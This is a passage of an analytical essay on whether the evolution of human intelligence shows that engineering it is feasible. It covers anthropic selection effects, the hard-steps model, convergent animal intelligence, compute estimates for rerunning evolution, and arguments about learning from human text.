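$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{first ten}) = \frac{\frac{1}{101} \times 1}{\frac{1}{101} \times 1 + \frac{100}{101} \times \frac{1}{100}} = \frac12$$

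The SSA result depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms, the discovery changes nothing and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The SIA result doesn't depend on this choice, because two effects cancel. Counting more observers in the class raises a hypothesis's probability, but it also makes your own situation a smaller share of the class, which lowers the probability by the same factor.

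Learning that evolution produced your ancestors is like learning that you are in a room at all. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member learns this in both scenarios, so under the SSA it is not evidence for either. Learning that sonar evolved on Earth is more like learning the room number. Suppose sonar evolved either on all planets with observers or on 1 percent of them, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Finding it on Earth then makes the first a hundred times as likely as the second.

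### A conclusion that comes too cheaply

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the selection effect is hardly a problem for the evolutionary argument. Non-hard Intelligence leads to about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so someone who began undecided should think it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Separate evidence that favored Hard Intelligence by a factor of 10²⁴ would barely matter. Shulman and Bostrom remark that a follower of the SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve.

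However, the SIA does not favour the scenarios in which intelligence evolves most easily. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, and we see no aliens. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few observers would find themselves on such an old planet. If it were common and able to cross space, other civilisations might have settled Earth before humans evolved. So the SIA fits best with intelligence that arises fairly reliably but slowly, and with some obstacle that stops civilisations from spreading afterwards.

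One reason to adopt the rule comes from betting. If everyone in God's rooms bets on tails before learning their room number, then over many tosses about 100 out of every 101 bets will win. But the rule has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Under the SIA, anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that the world is like that. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add the example of a theory that every planet has an absurdly large number of copies on "other planes". Only the number of observers favors this theory, yet the SIA would make it hard to refute. The number of copies is finite, so a defender could not answer this example by saying that infinite quantities cause trouble for most rules about probability.

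A more specific problem for the evolutionary argument is that someone who accepts the SIA gets premise 2′ mostly from counting possible observers and hardly at all from evolution. Shulman calls the SIA's support for easy intelligence "Almost an a priori argument", since it outweighs nearly any evidence. It would be almost as strong if no other animal on Earth were clever. People who think biology should decide how hard intelligence is to evolve therefore need evidence that still counts under the SSA.

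### Crows, elephants and octopuses

The selection effect guarantees that every innovation needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them happened twice or in a lineage leading to another animal. *Convergent evolution*, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages, is therefore evidence that the trait isn't a fluke.

To see how strong this evidence can be, suppose that an innovation has a constant chance of occurring and an average waiting time of β years. The chance that it occurs again during a further τ years is

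$$1 - e^{-\tau/\beta}$$

If an evolutionary step took a trillion years on average, the chance of it happening again within 300 million years would be about 3 in 10,000, so finding a repeat is a good reason to reject such a long wait. By this standard, multicellular life can't be astronomically hard to evolve, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that biologists think it arose independently more than 40 times.

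Intelligence up to a certain level also passes the test. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless remember, use tools and communicate visually. Shulman and Bostrom date our last common ancestor with crows to about 300 million years ago and with elephants to about 100 million. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools and have some sense of number.

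Crows are good evidence that intelligence is easy to produce only if birds and mammals evolved the important circuits separately. In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten argued that both had inherited them from their common ancestor. He had found that a region of the bird brain, the dorsal ventricular ridge, is wired much like the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain that handles reasoning. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different places, which suggested that they had evolved separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how one camp went on comparing adult circuits while the other studied embryos.

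In February 2025, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. They labelled newly formed neurons in chick embryos at several stages, tracked where the neurons ended up, and compared the results with mice and geckos. In all three animals, the adult circuit has one kind of neuron that receives signals from the senses, another that integrates them, and a third that sends the result to other parts of the brain. But the circuit develops differently. In the chick's ridge the receiving neurons form first, while in the mouse other neurons form before them, and the two structures come from different regions of the embryo. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the study, compares the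 circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

The researchers concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged. This strengthens the evolutionary argument, because the convergence extends to brain circuits as well as clever behaviour. But the circuits evolved from some of the same materials. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that the neurons that inhibit others are much the same in birds and mammals, and another 2025 study, described in Quanta Magazine, found shared stretches of DNA that influence how the two structures develop.

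Even if intelligence evolved separately in several lineages, it could still depend on a lucky trait they all inherited. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of eyes, which evolved many times but always rely on opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. An obscure feature of early neurons might similarly have made later intelligence possible, and might itself have been a fluke. Octopus intelligence doesn't rule this out, because the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans already had a nervous system.

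Another weakness is that clever behaviour may come from a design that doesn't extend to general intelligence, as with chess programs, which play superbly but can do little else. The same could be true of whatever makes crows clever. Finally, no animal outside the human lineage has reached human-level intelligence, though the first species to do so may prevent others from following. Humans have wiped out many species and now occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user.

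Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a worm-like ancestor, a hard step separates humans from animals such as crows, or the ancestral nervous system was unusually easy to extend and we exist only because of that luck. The evidence from animals rules out a very hard step between that nervous system and a crow's, but not an earlier or later one.

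### What the timing can show

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is of the same order as the time Earth stays habitable, although biology and the physics of stars seem largely unrelated. Carter used a habitable period of 10 billion years, the expected lifetime of the Sun. Later estimates allow for the Sun growing brighter and give about 5.5 billion years, which makes the match closer.

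Carter compared the time intelligence typically takes to evolve with the time a planet stays habitable. If intelligence typically takes much less time, we should have appeared early. If it takes about as long, the match would be a remarkable accident. If it takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the rare exceptions, which must produce it while they are still habitable, tend to do so late. Carter therefore concluded that the typical time is far longer and that intelligent life is rare. The argument assumes that we have no idea in advance how long intelligence should take, even to within a few powers of ten. Someone with a biological reason to expect billions of years wouldn't need to treat the match as an accident.

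Carter proposed that evolution would take so long because it had to get through one or more *hard steps*, innovations whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), illustrates the idea with a die. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws, but it counts as a hard step with only a dozen, because the average wait is 42 throws and most people will fail.

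The economist Robin Hanson uses an example with locks to show that looking only at successes can hide how hard a task was. Someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so almost everyone fails. In one successful run, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks took roughly their normal times. The other three took about equally long, although the hardest normally takes a hundred times as long as the easiest of the three. The result would look much the same if one lock normally took a million years. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) applies this to the origin of life, arguing that life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that its origin was easy.

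A way to picture the mathematics is to imagine throwing *n* darts at random along a line that represents the habitable period. If all *n* hard steps happened within that period, their dates are spread out like the darts. The last step happens by a given time only if every dart lands before it, so

$$P(\text{finished this early}) = \left(\frac{\text{time taken}}{\text{time available}}\right)^{n}$$

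Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. With seven hard steps, the probability of finishing this early is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, which agrees with Hanson's calculation. The probability is 51 percent with three steps, about 1 percent with twenty, and about two in ten billion with a hundred.

The 21 percent is the chance of arriving as early as we did if there were seven hard steps, not the chance that there were seven. It is too high to rule out seven, so Shulman and Bostrom's limit of fewer than eight is a soft one. Small changes in the dates also matter. Rounding them to 4 billion years taken out of 5.5 billion available lowers the chance to 11 percent. The timing does exclude a history with hundreds of hard steps, in which luck sped up evolution all the way from the first cells to humans.

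The same reasoning limits how many hard steps could have happened recently. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 6 million years ago, a tiny part of Earth's history, and two hard steps are unlikely to fall so close together. If there were seven hard steps and the last happened just now, the chance that any of the other six fell within the past 6 million years is about 0.8 percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step separates us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Shulman's slides extend this inference to the origin of primates, 55 to 85 million years ago, but it is weaker there because the chance rises to 7 to 11 percent.

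Even if there was at most one hard step, it could have been as hard as the million-year lock. Some kinds of luck would also leave no trace in the timing. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and colleagues describe "try-once" steps, where a planet gets one chance and either succeeds or fails for good. Shulman and Bostrom describe how this could apply to brains. Perhaps nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over every niche, and few designs can evolve into human-level intelligence. Earth's timeline would then look ordinary even though planets with a bad design would never reach that level.

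### Whether the steps were hard

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's reasoning into a statistical model. They chose up to four transitions (the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language) and used their dates to estimate how long each should be expected to take. They started with almost no assumptions about the expected times, giving equal probability to each power of ten from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated these probabilities using the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that we could exist only if every transition happened in time.

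The dates are strong evidence against very fast transitions, because an event that took a billion years probably doesn't have an expected time of a million. They are not similarly strong evidence against very slow transitions, because any civilisation that exists will find that all the transitions were completed within its planet's habitable period, however long their expected times. With three or four transitions, the final probability is about 99 percent that Earth had less than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence. They concluded that intelligent life is probably very rare.

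The estimated rarity of intelligence depends heavily on the starting assumptions. With three transitions, the model used by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave a 73 percent probability to such cases before it used any fossil dates. The dates removed most of the optimistic possibilities but could not distinguish a wait of a hundred billion years from one a million times longer. The researchers acknowledge this and calculate what would change the result. For even a tenth of the probability to go to cases where intelligence had more than a 10 percent chance, the three-transition model would have to assume that no transition has an expected time above about 40 billion years. They find that limit unreasonably strict. It seems so for the origin of life, which nobody knows how to explain, but less so for the evolution of intelligence in animals that already have large brains.

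If they are right, premise 2′ is false as Shulman and Bostrom define it, because most planets with life would not produce intelligence. But an engineer doesn't need to reinvent sex or the cell nucleus. For AI, the important question is how hard it was for intelligence to evolve once nervous systems existed, and intelligent life could be extremely rare even if that was easy. Of the four transitions, only the one to intelligence matters directly here, but their model treats everything from the first sexual organisms to human language as one step. They suggest that language may have needed a lucky combination of genetic changes, none of them useful on its own. Other researchers think language evolved gradually through natural selection, as the eye did.

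Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. Supporters of the model usually look for innovations that happened only once, and the five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues point out that an innovation can look unique without being improbable, because other lineages may have made it and died out. For example, an ancestor of plants and algae acquired its photosynthetic organelles from bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three species of its kind are known, and we would probably not know of them if they had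 lived and died out a billion years earlier. An innovation may also happen only once because the first lineage to make it occupies the niche, or changes the environment so that no other lineage can repeat it.

Mills and colleagues answer Carter's question of why humans arrived so late by arguing that they could not have arrived much earlier. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of Earth's history. Living things produced the oxygen, and it built up slowly. If every evolutionary innovation came fairly soon after the environment allowed it, luck isn't needed to explain why humans arrived late.

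Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that this leaves the timing of the steps unexplained. The main innovations are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable is about as long as the typical gap between them. The hard-steps model predicts both facts, which he thinks would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. His point is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. With the five popular candidates, the gaps range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years. Mills and colleagues also note that Hanson and others had proposed even spacing as a test for choosing candidates, so candidates that pass it aren't independent evidence of even spacing.

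The oxygen explanation and the hard-steps model can also be combined. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds long delays after some of them, while the planet slowly changes. If *T* is the habitable period and *D* the total delay, the expected date of the last of *n* steps is

$$\frac{nT + D}{n+1}$$

If there were no delays, humans appearing four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period would fit best with four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delays in a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, the best fit is between two and three steps. Watson thinks the most likely early hard steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and cells with a nucleus. Watson also counts the emergence of humans as a hard step, because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years.

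For the evolutionary argument, this last step matters more than the total. If Mills and colleagues are right, premise 2′ holds at least for planets that develop as Earth did. They also doubt that human intelligence is as special as it looks, since other animals use tools, solve problems and pass on learned behaviour. They present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not as a refutation of it. Watson's version has fewer hard steps, but one of them lies between clever animals and people, where it would be a problem for an engineer trying to build human-level intelligence. Telescopes may eventually help decide between the two accounts. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on suitable planets if there are no hard steps, and very rare if photosynthesis was one. But counting such planets would reveal little about the step from apes to humans.

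### What changes once engineers have working systems

The arguments so far concern what people can infer about engineering before any engineer has succeeded. By late 2026 AI systems wrote software and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. The selection effect does not apply to this evidence, because human beings would have existed whether or not their computers could prove theorems. A successful AI system is like sonar in Shulman's comparison, because if building it had been impossibly hard, we would expect not to see it.

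This makes premise 2′ less important. The evolutionary argument uses how hard intelligence was to evolve as indirect evidence of how hard it is to engineer, and direct evidence about engineering is better. Engineers can also build things that evolution would struggle to produce. Shulman gives the examples of supersonic flight and nuclear fission. So even a proof that intelligence was a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident would not show that engineers can't build it.

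But working AI systems don't show that intelligence was easy to evolve, either. Language models learn from human writing, so they benefit from any luck our ancestors had. This may matter most for language, which is a leading candidate for a hard step in human evolution and also the ability that people have recorded most thoroughly, in a form that machines can learn from. Engineers may have bypassed the hardest part of evolving intelligence by copying its results.

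The selection effect still matters for abilities that machines lack and can't easily learn from human records. If people have such an ability, it must be possible, but a blind search might not find it in a reasonable time. The selection effect matters even more for using evolution to estimate how much computation it takes to produce intelligence from scratch. If Earth was typical, simulating the relevant part of its history once should be enough, but if it was one lucky planet among a vast number, a programmer would have to simulate evolution on a great many planets before intelligence appeared.

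## How much computation it would take to match evolution's search

Suppose that Earth was typical, so that a programmer would have to rerun evolution only once. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how powerful a computer this would take, as a test of premise 3″, the claim that computers will be fast enough before long. They measured its power in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does each second. (FLOP, without the final S, counts operations in total, however long they take.)

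They estimated how many neurons a computer would have to simulate. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, a generous figure because most small insects may have only a few thousand, makes 10²⁴ neurons. Another factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect this total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

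The cost of each neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple mathematical model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS to run at natural speed. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which is electrically realistic, takes 1.2 million, and a model that divides the cell into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. In the other direction, a model that treats systems of neurons as units could cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one, or as little as 1 FLOPS per neuron. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than nature. If *c* is the cost per neuron,

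$$\text{FLOPS needed} = 10^{25} \times c \times 10^{9}$$

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total number of operations is about 3 × 10⁷ times the result.

| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year rerun | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems of neurons as units (cheapest) | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
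| Many compartments (dearest) | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end matches the table, but their inputs give 10³⁴ for the lower end. To get 10³¹, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of an operation per second. Perhaps they subtracted the reduction from using the models that need the least computation twice.

The correction strengthens their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would not be enough for a rerun of evolution's search. The fastest computer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and they assumed a tenfold gain every 6.7 years. At that rate, the fastest computer would reach almost exactly 10³¹ FLOPS, the bottom of their published range, after a century. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years.

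### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did a similar calculation as part of a forecast of when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took six quantities from biology, called anchors, as guesses at how much computation it would take to train such a system. The evolution anchor was the largest. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list its inputs: neurons appeared about 10¹⁶ seconds ago, about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, or 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives

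$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This estimate is nearly the same as the one in the first row of the table. Both amount to 10²⁵ operations per second for all the animals on Earth, and they differ by a factor of three only because of rounding, since a billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. But they agree only if we use the neuron model that needs the least computation. With the next least demanding model, they would differ by a factor of 3,000.

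Real training runs use far less computation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took almost 10²⁷ FLOP to train, over 50 million times as much as GPT-1 in 2018, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), which uses estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. Such estimates are uncertain. For Grok 4, an earlier model, Epoch AI had to rely largely on the developer's often vague public statements. But a tenfold error would hardly matter here, because 10⁴¹ is a hundred trillion times as large as 10²⁷.

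Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace it would reach 10⁴¹ in about 20 years. But companies have kept up the pace partly by spending more each year, and it is hard to see how they could keep doing that for two decades.

Cotra treated the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound, on the assumption that human designers are at least as efficient as natural selection, and gave it only 10 percent of the weight in the forecast. That forecast centred on the 2050s and now looks too late, for reasons that have little to do with evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, blames mainly the assumption that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. It also finds that the forecast barely changes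 if the human brain is the only anchor. (The post gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which doesn't match the inputs above.)

### What would lower or raise the cost

A literal rerun of evolution would waste most of its computation. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. Much of it also went into other things, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A programmer could select for intelligence alone, skip the lethal mutations and set gradually harder tests. The tests could take place in a simple artificial world and might need far less computation than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life.

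Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Those savings would reduce Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶. The first is a billion times more than GPT-6 Astra needed, and the last is about a two-thousandth of what GPT-1 needed. Because the amount of computation needed is so uncertain, the estimate gives premise 3″ almost no support. The largest savings look doubtful, though, since programmers have had enough computing power for a 10¹⁶ FLOP search for decades and none has evolved a human-level mind.

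*Gradient descent*, the method that trains today's neural networks, offers a saving that is easier to quantify. Natural selection acts on mutations that arise whether or not they help. Gradient descent calculates, for each of the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters), whether raising it would improve the score and by how much. Finding this out by trial and error would mean changing each of *N* parameters in turn, which takes *N* + 1 runs of the network. Gradient descent gets all *N* answers with roughly the computation of three runs. With a trillion parameters, that reduces the computation by a factor of several hundred billion.

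Gradient descent works only if the score changes smoothly with the parameters, and only after someone has chosen the network's basic design. Evolution had to find the design too, and its score wasn't smooth, because an animal either survives or doesn't. So the computation that gradient descent saves can't simply be subtracted from the amount needed to rerun evolution. The saving is a reason to use a different method rather than a rerun. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn would cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3 percent because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

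However, the estimates leave out the environment in which the animals lived. Jennifer Lin, in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, argues that a rerun would need a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs comparable to what evolution explored, and enough of a simulated body to connect the brain to its surroundings. How much computation this adds depends on the level of detail. Ahuja and Schmidt list figures from Nuño Sempere that range from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would be negligible in a total of 10⁴¹. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

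Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. That seems right, though nobody knows how simple the environment could be. Evolving robots in the real world would remove the need to simulate physics, but the process couldn't be sped up the way a simulation can, and repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

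Energy gives a rough check on all these figures. Ege Erdil took the total energy Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into computation at the greatest efficiency physics allows, which gave 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ with the efficiency of the whole body. They intended these as upper limits, yet both are a little below Cotra's estimate of what evolution used, so at least one of the calculations must be slightly off.

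The check is more useful for the most computationally demanding neuron model, which needs 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. By Erdil's figure, all the sunlight that ever reached Earth could not have powered that many operations. That row of the table therefore mostly measures how inefficiently a digital computer simulates a cell's chemistry, rather than how much the cell itself computes.

Matching evolution's search could also take more computation if Earth was unusually lucky. Erdil allows up to a million times more for this possibility, and someone who believes that intelligence depended on very unlikely evolutionary steps would allow much more.

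### The genome is too small to describe a brain

These estimates count what brains did, but animals don't pass their brains on to their offspring. They pass on genomes, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that a human genome is far too small to list the connections in a human brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the neuron at the end of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list would take

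$$10^{14} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each worth 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits. Even if it described nothing except wiring, it would be about 600,000 times too small to specify every connection in the brain. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify its wiring, because the worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Zador concludes that the human genome must instead contain compact rules for growing a brain. He calls this limit on the genome's capacity the genomic bottleneck, and suggests that it may be useful because it forces evolution to find rules that work in many circumstances.

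The human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, and most of it has nothing to do with intelligence, so the design engineers need to find may be small. One of Cotra's other anchors builds on this idea and assumes a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. But even a small design could take an enormous amount of computation to find, because there are 4 to the power of three billion possible genomes of human length.

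The bottleneck also means the genome can't contain what an adult knows. People learn arithmetic, history and most of their vocabulary from other people. A perfect rerun of evolution would therefore end with something like a newborn, which would still need an upbringing.

### Learning from what people wrote

The engineers who built language models used something like an upbringing instead of rerunning evolution. They trained a network to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, most of it by human authors, and then trained it further on tasks whose results they could score. This took more computation than a human upbringing but less than evolution. Another of Cotra's anchors, which Epoch AI calls the lifetime anchor, is the computation that a human brain performs while it matures. At a common estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. Training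 GPT-6 Astra took about a thousand times as much.

A thousand upbringings' worth of computation is very little for a network that began with random parameters instead of an evolved brain. The most natural explanation for why it was enough is that the training text already contained the results of evolution and culture, so training did not have to repeat the search for them.

Engineers would have to build a comparable system without human examples to show that they can bypass evolution's search altogether. In 2017, DeepMind did this for the board game Go. Its program AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules alone by playing against itself. It beat an earlier version, which had also learned from human games, by 100 games to 0. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can simulate it with little computation and every game has a clear winner. No system with the breadth of a language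 model has learned in this way.

Even if borrowing is the right description, models aren't necessarily limited to the level of the people they learned from, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each line has the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves. The author only had to multiply, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is much harder. No model can do this for very large primes, but the example shows that the training task can require more ability than the author needed to write the text.

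A more practical way to surpass the human level is to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing proofs and programs. Starting from human text has not stopped language models from proving theorems that no human had proved. Where answers can't be checked easily and reliably, as with long-term political judgment, a model depends more on human examples and human graders, and could be slower to surpass them.

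If engineers bypass the search, human level will have no special importance for their methods, just as AlphaGo Zero did not slow down when it reached the level of the best human players. The philosopher Jacob Browning hopes for something like this. In *AI May Be Smarter Than We Think*, Gardels reports Browning's argument that evolution can build only on solutions it has already found, and that making machines retrace our steps would waste their potential to find other kinds of intelligence. This is a reason to try to bypass the search, but it doesn't reduce the computation the search would take.

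### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Some cognitive scientists think that learning from human examples can't produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), set out to prove this mathematically. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions, with as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than a given length, such that

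$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here *Dₙ* is the distribution the situations come from, and *n* measures their size. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, so the fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some power of 1/*n*, and Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time. This standard is very low, yet van Rooij and colleagues call the task intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows too fast as *n* increases.

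The proof compares the task with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is known to be intractable if, as nearly all complexity theorists assume, the hardest problems in the class called NP have no efficient solution. In Perfect-vs-Chance, you receive samples of inputs and yes-or-no outputs. You are promised that either some short program predicts every output correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to work out which. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method of learning, you could give it the samples and check whether the program it found beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so she can't have such a method.

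Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a fast program can generate, whereas Dr. Ingenia's come from human behaviour. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on arbitrary data, and so be unable to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof is valid only if her method has to work on every such distribution. It then proves that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

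Guerzhoy substitutes image recognition for human behaviour to show that something must be wrong with the proof. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable, yet neural networks have labelled them well since 2012. It would even imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

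Human behaviour, like photographs, is highly structured. A record of chess games, for instance, contains only legal moves. A learning method can succeed if its built-in assumptions suit the structure of its data, as they do in some image-recognition networks. The website Neerlandistiek (2024), in its account of a talk by van Rooij, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and engineers spend much of their time looking for such assumptions.

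Guerzhoy also considers whether the proof could be repaired by pointing to behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ciphers whose output nobody can predict without the key. But a system that can't guess a secret cipher's output could still be human-like, and if the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become easy. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy claims only that it is still an open question whether learning human behaviour is tractable.

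Language models seem to pass the test in the definition easily, since they choose suitable replies far more often than they would by chance. This doesn't strictly refute the theorem, which is about how the work grows with *n*, not about any one system. But it makes human behaviour less likely to be among the unlearnable cases.

Evolution also looks like a counterexample, because it produced human minds. Defenders of the proof answer that evolution had eons, while companies build AI systems in months or years, but extra time helps little with an exponentially hard problem. If each additional bit in the description of a situation doubled the work, evolution's 10⁴¹ operations would be enough for only about 136 bits, or 17 typed characters. So evolution must have either been extraordinarily lucky or solved an easier problem than the general one.

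Evolution's problem was clearly easier in one respect, because natural selection didn't have to reproduce the behaviour of an existing species. Any animal that survived and bred would do. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly argue from this that evolution never solved AI-by-Learning. But an engineer who wants a machine that outperforms people doesn't need it to behave like a person either.

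## From matching the human brain to exceeding it

Engineers who hope to exceed human intelligence have no example in nature to follow, but they can ask why human intelligence did not evolve further. If brains are already close to the limit that physics allows, machines can at best match them, but machines could become much more intelligent if what held evolution back applies only to animals.

### Limits that apply only to animals

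The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, roughly 20 watts, and our ancestors had to get that energy from food. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Bigger brains take longer to mature, which leaves more time for a child to die before it has children of its own. A data centre can draw a million times as much power as a brain, and its size isn't limited by childbirth.

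Neurons are also slow. Most fire no more than a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip completes billions of cycles in the same time. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, over a million times slower than light in an optical fibre. The brain makes up for this by using billions of neurons at once. The common estimate is that it performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a rate no computer reached until 2008. But a machine that thought exactly like a person, only a thousand times faster, would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. In a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being would be far more capable than us even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours.

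Software is also easy to copy. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon must start from scratch, but a trained program can run on thousands of machines the same day. Hendrycks (2023), an AI safety researcher, adds in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems could change any part of their own code as easily as they could change any other program. Making a change is that easy, but knowing which change would help is harder.

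All this suggests that evolution stopped short of the physical limit, but it does not show how much intelligence a machine would gain by escaping an animal's constraints. Greater brain size, for example, does not bring a proportional gain in intelligence, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's without making the elephant three times as intelligent.

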